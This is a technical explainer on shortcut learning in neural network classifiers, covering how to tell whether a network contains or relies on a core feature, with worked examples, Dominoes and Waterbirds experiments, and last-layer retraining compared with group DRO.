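# Shortcut and Core Features in the Same Neural Network: Which One Drives the Output, and When Training Changes It

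## What it means for a network to contain a feature and to rely on it

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into categories using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes the weights on labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. Any pattern that predicts the label will lower the training error, even if it has nothing to do with what the label means. If most photographs of cows also show grass, a network can do well by responding to the grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such cases under the name shortcut learning and defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions.

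When such a network misclassifies a cow on a beach, training may never have produced an internal signal for the animal, or the network may have that signal but give more weight to its signal for grass. The error looks the same in both cases, but the first requires the network to learn something new, while the second only requires it to reweight what it already computes.

### The two parts of a classifier

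Most classifiers split into two parts. All the layers except the last form the feature extractor, which turns an input x into a list of numbers h₁(x), …, h_d(x), the network's activations. The last layer is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score(x) = w₁h₁(x) + … + w_d h_d(x) + b

With two categories, the sign of the score decides the answer. The last layer can only change how much each activation counts, so it cannot recover information the extractor has discarded. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) based a repair on this split in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, last-layer retraining, freezes the extractor and fits a new last layer on chosen data.

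For example, a network might be trained to tell cows from camels on 1,000 photographs, 500 of each animal. The animal is the core feature, the property that defines the correct label. The ground is a shortcut feature (many papers say "spurious feature") because it correlates with the label in these photographs but doesn't define it. Suppose that 475 cows stand on grass and 25 on sand, while 475 camels stand on sand and 25 on grass. The ground then indicates the correct label in 950 photographs, so the agreement rate is 95 percent. The other 50 are conflict inputs, on which the ground and the animal indicate different labels.

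Average accuracy barely reflects those 50. A network that responded to the ground alone would score 95 percent. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) therefore splits the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value, and reports accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. For the ground-only network, this worst-group accuracy is 0 percent. One of the paper's experiments classified hair colour in celebrity portraits, with gender as the shortcut, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. A network trained by empirical risk minimisation, the ordinary method that minimises average training loss with no correction for shortcuts, reached 94.8 percent accuracy on average and 41.1 percent on its worst group.

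### A network with two weights

An example with two activations, c and s, shows the difference between containing a feature and relying on it. Suppose a network's last layer computes 3s + 1c, where c is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, s is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and a positive score means "cow".

| Photograph | c | s | 3s + c | Answer | s + 3c | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +1 | +1 | +4 | cow | +4 | cow |
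| Cow on sand | +1 | −1 | −2 | camel (wrong) | +2 | cow |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −1 | −4 | camel | −4 | camel |
| Camel on grass | −1 | +1 | +2 | cow (wrong) | −2 | camel |

With a weight of 3 on the ground and 1 on the animal, the network is right whenever the two agree and wrong on every conflict input. Multiplying the score by the correct label (+1 or −1) gives the margin, which measures how strongly the output favours the correct answer. The margin is the sum of a core part, which is always +1 here, and a shortcut part, which is +3 when the two features agree and −3 when they conflict. The margin is therefore 4 on the easy photographs and −2 on the conflict inputs.

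The network already contains the feature it needs, since c separates cows from camels perfectly. Swapping the two weights, as in the right-hand columns, corrects every error without changing the extractor. With positive weights, any core weight larger than the shortcut weight would also work. A network's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and everything else stays fixed. In the original network, changing grass to sand moves the score by 6, while changing the cow to a camel moves it by 2. After the swap, the figures are 2 and 6, so the repaired network still relies on the ground a little, but never enough to change the answer.

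At an agreement rate of 100 percent, both networks classify every training photograph correctly with a margin of 4, so the data do not favor the better weights. At 95 percent, the 50 conflict photographs push the core weight up. In this toy case, where c is flawless, enough training under the usual loss would eventually make the core weight larger than the shortcut weight. In real networks, the activations carry the core feature with noise and training stops after a limited time, so the shortcut weight can remain larger.

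### Three tests and their blind spots

In a real network, researchers cannot look up the weights on "cow" and "grass", because each feature is spread over many activations. They mostly use three indirect tests instead.

The most direct measure is accuracy on conflict inputs. Low accuracy shows that the shortcut outweighs the core feature, but not whether the core feature is present, since a network with no cow signal and the 3-and-1 network both get 0 percent. Real networks can also get 0 percent, a pattern researchers call extreme simplicity bias. A network can have high accuracy and still be influenced by the shortcut. The network with swapped weights gets every input right, but the ground still affects its score.

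The conflict inputs also have to be new to the network. The portrait classifier of Sagawa and colleagues classified 99.9 percent of its worst group correctly in training but still failed on that group in testing. A test set that resembles the training set contains too few conflict inputs, if any, to reveal which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues illustrated this by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned location. A network that counted white pixels would also have done well on the images with the original layout, since the moons were smaller.

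Another test is to remove the shortcut, or randomise it, and measure accuracy again. Removing it measures what the network can do without the shortcut. In the 3-and-1 network, setting s to 0 leaves a score of c and an accuracy of 100 percent. Giving each photograph a random ground instead turns half of them into conflict inputs, and the resulting accuracy of 50 percent shows how much harm the shortcut does when it is uninformative.

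It is hard to change an input so that its shortcut no longer gives evidence for any answer. Kirichenko and colleagues used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut, and removed it by painting that half black. But a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a black patch may itself be evidence for "1". A cleaner test is possible when a change to the input is known not to affect the right answer. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching those values unevenly while keeping their order cannot change which one wins. The model's R² (1 is perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the mean) nevertheless fell from 0.85 to 0.23 on the stretched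 problems. A model limited to inputs that the stretching does not affect scored 0.45 both before and after.

The remaining test uses a linear probe, a simple linear classifier that researchers train separately from the network to predict a feature from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the feature is decodable. The main weakness, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, is that the network and the probe learn in separate steps, so the probe's success shows that the activations correlate with the feature but not that the network uses it. A probe for c scores 100 percent on both the 3-and-1 network and the repaired one.

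A network can contain a feature that is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language networks of a now outdated kind to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only sentence pairs with main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense with about 82 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and did no better on networks whose training data mixed the tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison on the full training data, replacing those vectors with random ones cut the probe's accuracy on the simplest network from 84 to 60 percent.

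Newer networks show the same gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output, in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned an image network to count black shapes on a grid. They then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90 percent accuracy from the patches that held objects, but copying those activations didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying activations did change the answer. The experiment used one network and 20 pairs of synthetic images.

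For language models the evidence is less clear-cut. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, by breaking the model's activations into thousands of small components. Some components weighed heavily in the probe and also strongly affected the model's true-or-false answer. Deleting these flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 percent. When the researchers chose the components on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent for the first group against 8.5 percent for the probe-only components.

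A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions one possible reason, which is that the information is left over from earlier processing and no later layer uses it. A linear probe's failure is also ambiguous, because a feature can be present in a form that no linear classifier can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) illustrates this with non-linear probes that recover sentence structure better than linear ones do.

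Probes are more useful for studying shortcuts with the right data and layer. A probe for "cow" trained on photographs where the animal always matches the background may detect the ground instead, so Kirichenko and colleagues fitted theirs on data with equal numbers from every group. The layer matters because the network's last layer is linear, so new last-layer weights could use whatever a linear probe can decode from the final activations. A probe on those activations therefore shows whether new weights could make the network rely on the core feature, though not whether it already does.

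### The pneumonia classifier, and a formal definition

Retellings of the best-known medical example often lose this distinction. In the common version, which Geirhos and colleagues also give, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) were more careful in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random pneumonia case above a random other case. After training on Mount Sinai and NIH images,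 the network reached 0.931 on new images from those two sites and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone reached 0.861 on the two training sites.

The evidence about the metal token comes from a separate network, which the researchers trained to identify the hospital. It was right on 99.95 percent of the NIH images, and heatmaps of its activity lit up where technicians had placed the token. The images therefore contain enough information to identify the hospital, but this doesn't show whether the pneumonia network used the token. Even the hospital-identifying network did not need it, since on average 73 percent of the image regions it examined were each enough to identify the site with near certainty.

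Evidence that the network relies on hospital identity comes from a different experiment. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia prevalence was always 5 percent overall, and only the split of cases between the two hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the two training sites and 0.732 on Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training sites and 0.641 on Indiana. A network that relied on hospital identity would produce this pattern, though the Indiana scores are rough because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases.

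Definitions of a shortcut stayed informal for years. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, proposed one that builds conflict into the definition. For two features α and β, collect all pairs of inputs that differ in α and share β, and all pairs that share α and differ in β. For each collection k, compute

S_k = (share of pairs to which the model gives the same answer) − (share of pairs with the same true label)

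Feature α is a shortcut relative to β, for that model, if S_α < S_β, and the shortcut bias is (S_β − S_α)/2, which ranges from 0 to 1. If α is the ground and β is the animal, two cows on different ground share a label, but the 3-and-1 network gives them different answers, so S_α = 0 − 1 = −1. A cow and a camel on the same ground have different labels but get the same answer, so S_β = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is therefore 1. If the weights are swapped, the answers match the labels on every pair. The bias is then 0, although the ground still changes the score by 2, because the definition counts only changes in the answer, not changes in the margin.

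Tanaka and colleagues define spurious features by the data instead of the model. They call a feature spurious if it adds information about the label beyond the core feature in training but not in deployment. Hospital identity comes close to this, because the same film was more likely to be labeled pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where labeling was more liberal. The grass doesn't meet the definition, because the animal fully determines the label and the ground adds no information at any agreement rate. Yet the 3-and-1 network follows the ground on every photograph. The looser sense of "shortcut feature", a property that predicts the label in training without defining it, covers both cases.

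## Digits paired with pictures: networks that follow only the easier half

Dominoes images let the experimenter control both features, which helps in testing whether a network contains a feature that it doesn't rely on. Each image stacks a handwritten digit on top of a picture that is harder to classify, like the two halves of a domino. In the best-known version, the digit is a 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard digit collection, and the picture is a small photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10, a standard photograph collection. Zeros always come with cars and ones with trucks, so either half is enough to sort the images. By convention, the photograph is the core feature and the digit is the shortcut, although nothing in the data distinguishes core from shortcut as long as the halves always agree.

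### Shuffling one half at a time

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built this version to study simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest predictive feature available. They call a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as that feature allows. If all negative examples lie left of zero on a number line and all positive ones lie right of it, the boundary needs one cut. If the two classes alternate over five stretches of the line (a "5-slab"), it needs four. The definition applies exactly to the paper's synthetic data, which are lists of 50 numbers with one easy coordinate and 49 harder ones. It applies to the images only by analogy, with the digit in the role of the easy coordinate.

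Their test randomises one half at a time, by replacing the top or bottom half of each test image with the same half of another image drawn at random. Accuracy after this shuffling is not enough to show that a network ignores the half left unchanged. The 3-and-1 network of the previous section drops to 50 percent accuracy when the grounds are random, but the animal still affects its scores. Cows score +4 or −2 and camels score −4 or +2, so the cow scores higher in three pairs out of four. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the scores by computing an AUC. They calculated it from precision and recall, but 0.5 again marks chance.

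Four image networks, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, gave the same result. Shuffling the digits lowered the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.54 for all three pairings of digits and photographs. When the photographs were shuffled instead, the AUC stayed at 1.00 and the scores hardly changed. The photograph therefore had practically no weight in the output, unlike the animal in the 3-and-1 network, which is outweighed but still counts. Yet GoogLeNet reached 95.4 percent when it trained on the photographs alone, so they were almost as good a guide to the label as the digits. Because the scores hardly changed, a network is also about as confident about a 1 above a car as about a 1 above a truck, so low confidence can't be used to flag mismatched images.

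Lack of capacity does not explain why the networks ignore the harder features. On the synthetic data, a network with 2,000 hidden units followed the one easy coordinate even when 249 harder ones predicted the label equally well. When the researchers removed the easy coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the harder ones and reached 100 percent accuracy. The harder features still went unused when the researchers averaged several separately trained networks or used adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors.

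The bias persisted even when the easy feature was less predictive. In another synthetic dataset, the easy coordinate allowed at most 95 percent accuracy, while each of the harder coordinates allowed 100. The networks still relied on the easy coordinate alone and got 94 to 95 percent on new data, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Their higher accuracy on the training data, 98 to 99.9 percent, suggests that they memorised most of the training examples that the easy coordinate misclassified instead of learning the harder features.

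### What remains in the activations

The shuffling test measures the output, so it doesn't show whether the activations just before the last layer still separate cars from trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues studied that question in 2022. They trained a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, from random weights on three kinds of Dominoes images. The top half was always a 0 or a 1. The bottom half was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress (from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing), or a car or a truck. The bottom half always determined the label, and the top digit agreed with the label in 95, 99 or 100 percent of the training images.

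At an agreement rate of 100 percent, worst-group accuracy was 0 percent on all three kinds of image, which matches the results of Shah and colleagues. The researchers then fitted a linear probe to the final activations, using balanced held-out images. Even in the networks that had scored 0 percent, the probe recovered the bottom half with high accuracy for the 7s and 9s and for the clothing, but not for the cars and trucks. At 95 and 99 percent agreement, the probe did well on all three kinds and came close to the accuracy of a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone.

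As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits only and then refitted its last layer on complete images. It reached 92.5 percent on the 7s and 9s, 92.1 percent on the clothing and 61.4 percent on the cars and trucks. At 100 percent agreement, the networks trained on both halves did no better than the control on the clothing or on the cars and trucks, but did clearly better on the 7s and 9s, at 99 percent against 92.5. The clothing could be decoded from these networks, but probably because features that tell a 0 from a 1 also happen to separate a coat from a dress. Below 100 percent agreement, the networks trained on both halves beat the control on all three kinds of image, which is good evidence that they had learned something from the bottom half.

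The two papers are compatible because they measure different things under mostly different conditions. Shah and colleagues examined only the output, and on the image data they tested only perfect agreement. The experiments overlap on cars and trucks at 100 percent agreement, where the photograph has no effect on the output and is barely decodable. Kirichenko and colleagues add that a network can score 0 percent and still encode the core feature if the harder half is not too hard, and that a small share of conflict inputs makes even the photographs decodable.

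The researchers published the Dominoes decoding results mostly as a chart, but they gave exact figures for a companion experiment. In it, a small network sorted digits into five classes, each usually paired with a particular colour. They then refitted the network's last layer on held-out images with random colours.

| Agreement between colour and label | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer |
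|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without any link between colour and label got 94.5 percent. As agreement between colour and label rises from 80 to 95 percent, the output deteriorates quickly, but the information in the activations barely changes. That information declines later, between 95 and 99.5 percent agreement. The 77.3 percent in the bottom row has no colour-only control, so it may partly reflect how easy digits are to read from almost any set of image features.

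### When training removes the harder feature

A feature that stays decodable but doesn't affect the output is unused, while a feature that is less decodable after training than it was in the same network before training is suppressed. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured suppression in *What shapes feature representations?* by probing networks before and after training. Their images showed objects in ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures. Probes decoded all three properties better than chance even from two standard image networks (AlexNet and ResNet-50) with random weights. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

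When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, training made colour nearly perfectly decodable, while shape became less decodable in some layers of AlexNet than before training. When shape and texture were the redundant pair, training strengthened shape rather than texture. In each case, the strengthened feature was the one that had been easier to decode from the untrained network. But when only one feature predicted the label perfectly and the other matched it in at most 90 percent of images, the feature that defined the label always became more decodable than in the untrained network.

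A further experiment in the paper used lists of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. Half of each list held an easy feature that a single linear layer can compute, and the other half held a hard one based on XOR, which tests whether two bits differ and can't be computed by adding up the bits. The hard feature matched the label 90 percent of the time. When the easy feature matched the label 80 percent of the time, the network already relied on it, even though the hard feature was more accurate. A probe could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and non-linear probes did little better. Single input bits could still be recovered with around 80 percent accuracy even when their half of the list was useless for the task, so the network kept information about the hard feature's bits but no longer combined them.

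Even when the two features agree on less than 100 percent of the training inputs, the core feature may not survive. If the errors of the two features were independent, they disagreed on about a quarter of the inputs in the XOR experiment, far more than in any of the Dominoes sets. The noisy synthetic data of Shah and colleagues also contained examples that the easy coordinate got wrong. In both cases, a linear classifier can learn nothing from the hard feature, because the XOR answer is uncorrelated with any single bit and the slabs are symmetric around zero. A linear classifier can learn a little from the cars and trucks, as the control network's 61.4 percent shows, and training on conflict inputs can build on that. This explanation fits the results, but none of the three papers tested it directly. The size of the training set may matter too. Hermann and Lampinen used only 256 examples,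 and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features only once there is enough data to make the extra complexity worthwhile.

Whether a probe finds the photograph also depends on the layer. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, probed a ResNet-50 at several depths during ordinary training on the digit-and-photograph images, with the digit and photograph always in agreement. The photograph was partly decodable from the earlier layers and less so from the later ones. A probe on the final activations can therefore miss a feature that the network computed in an earlier layer.

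### A proof for networks with one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues proved a version of their result for a small network and one artificial dataset, whose d input coordinates include one easy coordinate and one 3-slab coordinate. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the easy coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the 3-slab coordinate, which have hardly moved from their random starting values.

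Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, cover a much wider family of datasets. They define simplicity bias without naming the features in advance. A network has this bias if its output depends only on a small set of directions in the input space, and a separate network can classify well from the remaining part of the input. Replacing that remaining part with the same part of another input leaves the biased network's output nearly unchanged.

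The theorem assumes that the input coordinates are independent of each other once the label is known. On the first coordinate, positive examples lie at or above some value γ and negative ones at or below −γ, with γ at least 1, so one cut separates them. No other coordinate allows this, because its negative examples include 0 while its positive examples include both −1 and +1. At least one of these other coordinates nevertheless determines the label perfectly. The network is infinitely wide, and training starts from weights on a scale that lets the hidden layer change substantially (the "rich" regime). If training converges, and some technical conditions hold, the result is, up to a constant factor,

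score(x) = max(0, 1 + γx₁) − max(0, 1 − γx₁)

The score depends only on x₁. For γ = 1, it is 2 when x₁ = 1 and −2 when x₁ = −1, regardless of how many other coordinates there are or what values they take.

The network uses only the first coordinate because this maximises its margin, which here means the strength of its output. An earlier theorem shows that training of this kind, if it converges, ends at the network with the largest possible margin for a fixed total size of the weights. The classes lie at least 2γ apart on the first coordinate and at most 1 apart on any other, so, roughly speaking, each unit of weight adds more margin on the first. Shah and colleagues had described simplicity bias as a sacrifice of margin, but they meant the distance from an input to the decision boundary, which does shrink when a network ignores useful features.

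In the limit that the theorem describes, every hidden unit responds to x₁ alone, so the other coordinates are completely suppressed and no probe could recover them from the hidden layer. Morwani and colleagues also proved a narrower result for the "lazy" regime, in which the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values. These units still respond to all the coordinates, so the unused features should remain at least partly readable, though the proof covers the output, not probes. The theorem also assumes perfect agreement and a single hidden layer, and they didn't extend it to deeper networks.

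### The digit narrows the options and the picture decides

Real shortcuts often predict the label only partly. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, reproduced this in training images by pairing each digit with two classes of photograph. The digit 1 appeared with cars and cats, the other digit appeared with trucks and dogs, and the label was always the photograph's class. The digit narrowed the four possible labels to two, and the network needed the photograph to choose between them.

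On test images that mixed digits and photographs freely, the network used the digit to narrow the choice to two classes, then used the photograph to choose between them. It classified 99.73 percent of the images with a 1 as either car or cat, and 99 percent of the dogs that appeared with a 1 as cats. Overall accuracy was 49.24 percent, about what one would expect when half of the test images carry a digit that excludes the right answer. The network still distinguished vehicles from animals 96.83 percent of the time, close to the 98.30 percent of a network trained on the photographs alone.

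Retraining the last layer on mixed images raised accuracy from 49.24 to 68.12 percent, compared with 87.75 percent for the network trained on photographs alone. A network that could only tell vehicles from animals and guessed the rest would score about 50 percent, so the final activations kept some of the information needed to tell a car from a truck, but much of it was missing. Within each digit's pair, the network had to tell a vehicle from an animal, so it learned that distinction well. It never had to tell a car from a truck, because the digit already separated them. A network can therefore learn one part of a core feature well and another part poorly.

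### Revisions since 2025

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) is one of two later papers that revisit the Dominoes result. It uses the images of Shah and colleagues and treats the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as its most important features. It reports that, by this measure, networks generally do respond to the photograph. That would be evidence that the network contains information about the photograph, but it doesn't overturn the result of the shuffling test, which measures what affects the output.

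*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) challenges the idea that the bias is unavoidable. It used collages of digits and photographs with ten classes. A network with the usual activation function, max(0, x), relied only on the digits and scored no better than chance (10 percent) when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then let the shape of the activation function be learned, and the version they optimised for photographs shifted reliance towards them. Shah and colleagues had tried four ready-made activation functions on their synthetic data and found no such shift. However, the researchers tuned the learned function on validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, which provided information about the intended feature that the training set lacked. Even so, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs with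 no competing digit.

The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, may also matter. The older experiments usually used stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Shah and colleagues also tried Adam, a common alternative that scales the step for each weight separately, and saw the same extreme bias under perfect agreement. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared the two optimisers on Dominoes images at 95 percent agreement, where training includes some conflict inputs to learn from, and argues that Adam is less prone to simplicity bias.

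*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that the benefit of Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads learning more evenly across features, depends on the data. The experiment used digits with an added pixel as the shortcut, and varied the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, and SGD did better than Muon because it favours the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, the same bias led SGD to the shortcut, and Muon did better because it learned both features at once.

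## Waterbirds: retraining only the last layer

Each Waterbirds image shows a real bird in a natural scene, which makes the dataset closer to ordinary image recognition than Dominoes, whose images stack two unrelated pictures. Sagawa and colleagues assembled Waterbirds in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds of either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). It has since become a standard benchmark for shortcut learning. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The label is the kind of bird, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut.

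In the training set, 95 percent of each kind of bird appears on the matching background:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Kirichenko and colleagues list these four sizes in the reverse order, which would make landbirds on water the smallest group. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset and report 56 waterbirds on land.

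In the validation and test sets, unlike in the training set, half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds appear on each background. The background is therefore uncorrelated with the bird type, and there are enough waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. To report average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.

### Removing the background

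Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of several versions of the dataset. As is usual for Waterbirds, they started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They then tested each network on normal images and on images of the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
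|---|---|---|
| 50% agreement | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% agreement | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% agreement | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

As agreement rises from 50 to 100 percent, accuracy on the worst group falls by more than 50 points, while accuracy on the grey images hardly changes. When there is no misleading background, the network that never trained on a conflict image recognises the birds about as well as the one trained on balanced data.

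Whatever replaces a removed shortcut can itself push the network towards one class, as the black patches in the Dominoes images may have done. This is less of a worry here because the worst-group score would reflect such a push. Without the background, the groups differ only in the kind of bird, so the score is the network's accuracy on whichever kind it classifies worse. If the grey background had pushed many answers towards "landbird", it would have lowered the accuracy on waterbirds.

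The network in the last row trained only on grey images, so it could not learn a link between background and label, yet it scored only 75.2 percent on normal images. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently cause errors by themselves. The balanced network is therefore the better reference for the others, and the network trained with 95 percent agreement scores about 18 points below it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network classified the background and the kind of bird was the shortcut. The results were nearly the same. At 100 percent agreement, worst-group accuracy was 36.1 percent on normal images and 92.7 percent on backgrounds without birds. In the Dominoes images of cars and trucks, the network relied on the digit, and the photograph had practically no effect. In Waterbirds, neither feature dominates in that way, and each can mislead the network when the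 other defines the label.

### The output as a sum of two parts

To find out how a network could do so well on grey and so badly on normal images, Kirichenko and colleagues compared its scores on three versions of each test image: the complete image, the bird on grey, and the background without the bird. The score for the complete image was close to the sum of the other two:

score(image) ≈ score(bird alone) + score

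They call this logit additivity. A logit is the score a network gives a class before converting it into a probability. The bird-only scores followed the complete scores more closely than the background-only scores did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a positive score means "waterbird", a gull contributes +2 and a forest contributes −3. The gull in the forest scores −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. On a grey background the same gull scores about +2 and is classified correctly. A pelican that contributes +4 would score +1 in the forest and also be classified correctly. The network fails on a conflict image only when the background contributes more than the bird, which is why its worst-group accuracy can be 73.8 or 38.4 percent instead of 0. In the two-weight network described earlier, every cow contributed the same amount, so the network failed on every conflict image.

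The evidence for additivity is a set of scatter plots for a network trained on this one dataset, and the sum is only an approximation. This evidence also concerns only the output, not the activations that produce it. If every activation mixed bird and background in the same proportion, no new last-layer weights could reduce the influence of one without reducing that of the other. The experiments on parity functions address more directly whether neurons specialise in one feature. For Waterbirds, the practical test is to fit a new last layer and see whether the errors disappear.

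### The procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of last-layer retraining Deep Feature Reweighting. It works as follows.

1. Train the whole network on the ordinary training set, shortcut included. This step needs no information about groups.
2. Run the validation images through the trained network and save the inputs to its last layer. For a ResNet-50, that is 2,048 activations per image.
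3. Keep every validation image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. In this balanced set, the shortcut and the label are unrelated.
4. Rescale each activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, discard the old last layer, and fit a new one to the balanced set by logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

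With labels y of +1 or −1, the fit in step 4 chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·h(xᵢ) + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where h(x) is the list of activations. The expression yᵢ(w·h(xᵢ) + b) is the margin, so the first sum is large when the network favours wrong answers. The second sum is the ℓ1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. To choose λ, the researchers fit the layer on half of the validation data with each of seven candidate values, check worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refit on all of it with the best value.

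Retraining the last layer reduces reliance on the shortcut mainly because the retraining data is balanced. The earlier 3-and-1 network has a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018 when the two features agree, and a margin of −2 and a loss of 2.127 when they conflict. On data with 95 percent agreement, its average loss is 0.124. Setting the shortcut weight to 0 and leaving the core weight at 1 makes every margin 1 and raises the loss to 0.313. On balanced data, the same change lowers the average loss from 1.07 to 0.313, even though the activations and the loss function are the same.

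The ℓ1 penalty matters because the balanced set is small. On Waterbirds it has about 500 images for fitting 2,048 weights, so many different weightings classify every image correctly. The penalty sets many weights to zero, which discards activations that aren't needed. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9 percent with the penalty and 87.7 percent without it. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, it was 88.3 percent with the penalty and 86.0 percent without it. Averaging several fits helps for a similar reason. On CelebA, a single fit reached about 85 percent and an average of three reached 88.6.

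The method of balancing the data also affects the results. Instead of discarding images from the larger groups, researchers can keep them all and draw from each group equally often, repeating the rare images. This alternative reached 89.2 percent on Waterbirds, whose validation set is already fairly balanced, but only 67.7 percent on CelebA, whose validation set is as unbalanced as its training set.

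Retraining more than the last layer does not help. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last two layers from scratch on the balanced validation images, the results were the same as or slightly worse than with the last layer alone. When they retrained every layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6 percent. A few hundred images are enough to reweight existing features but not to learn new ones.

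### Results and the comparison with Group DRO

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on the two image datasets already described and on two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the network must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which often occurs in contradictions. In CivilComments, the network must decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The networks for the text tasks were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018.

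The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

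Sagawa and colleagues proposed group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) in 2019, and in 2022 it was the usual method to compare against. It minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, rather than the average loss. In practice, it keeps a weight for each group, raises that weight when the group's loss is high, and scales each example's influence on the network by its group's weight. It changes every layer, unlike last-layer retraining.

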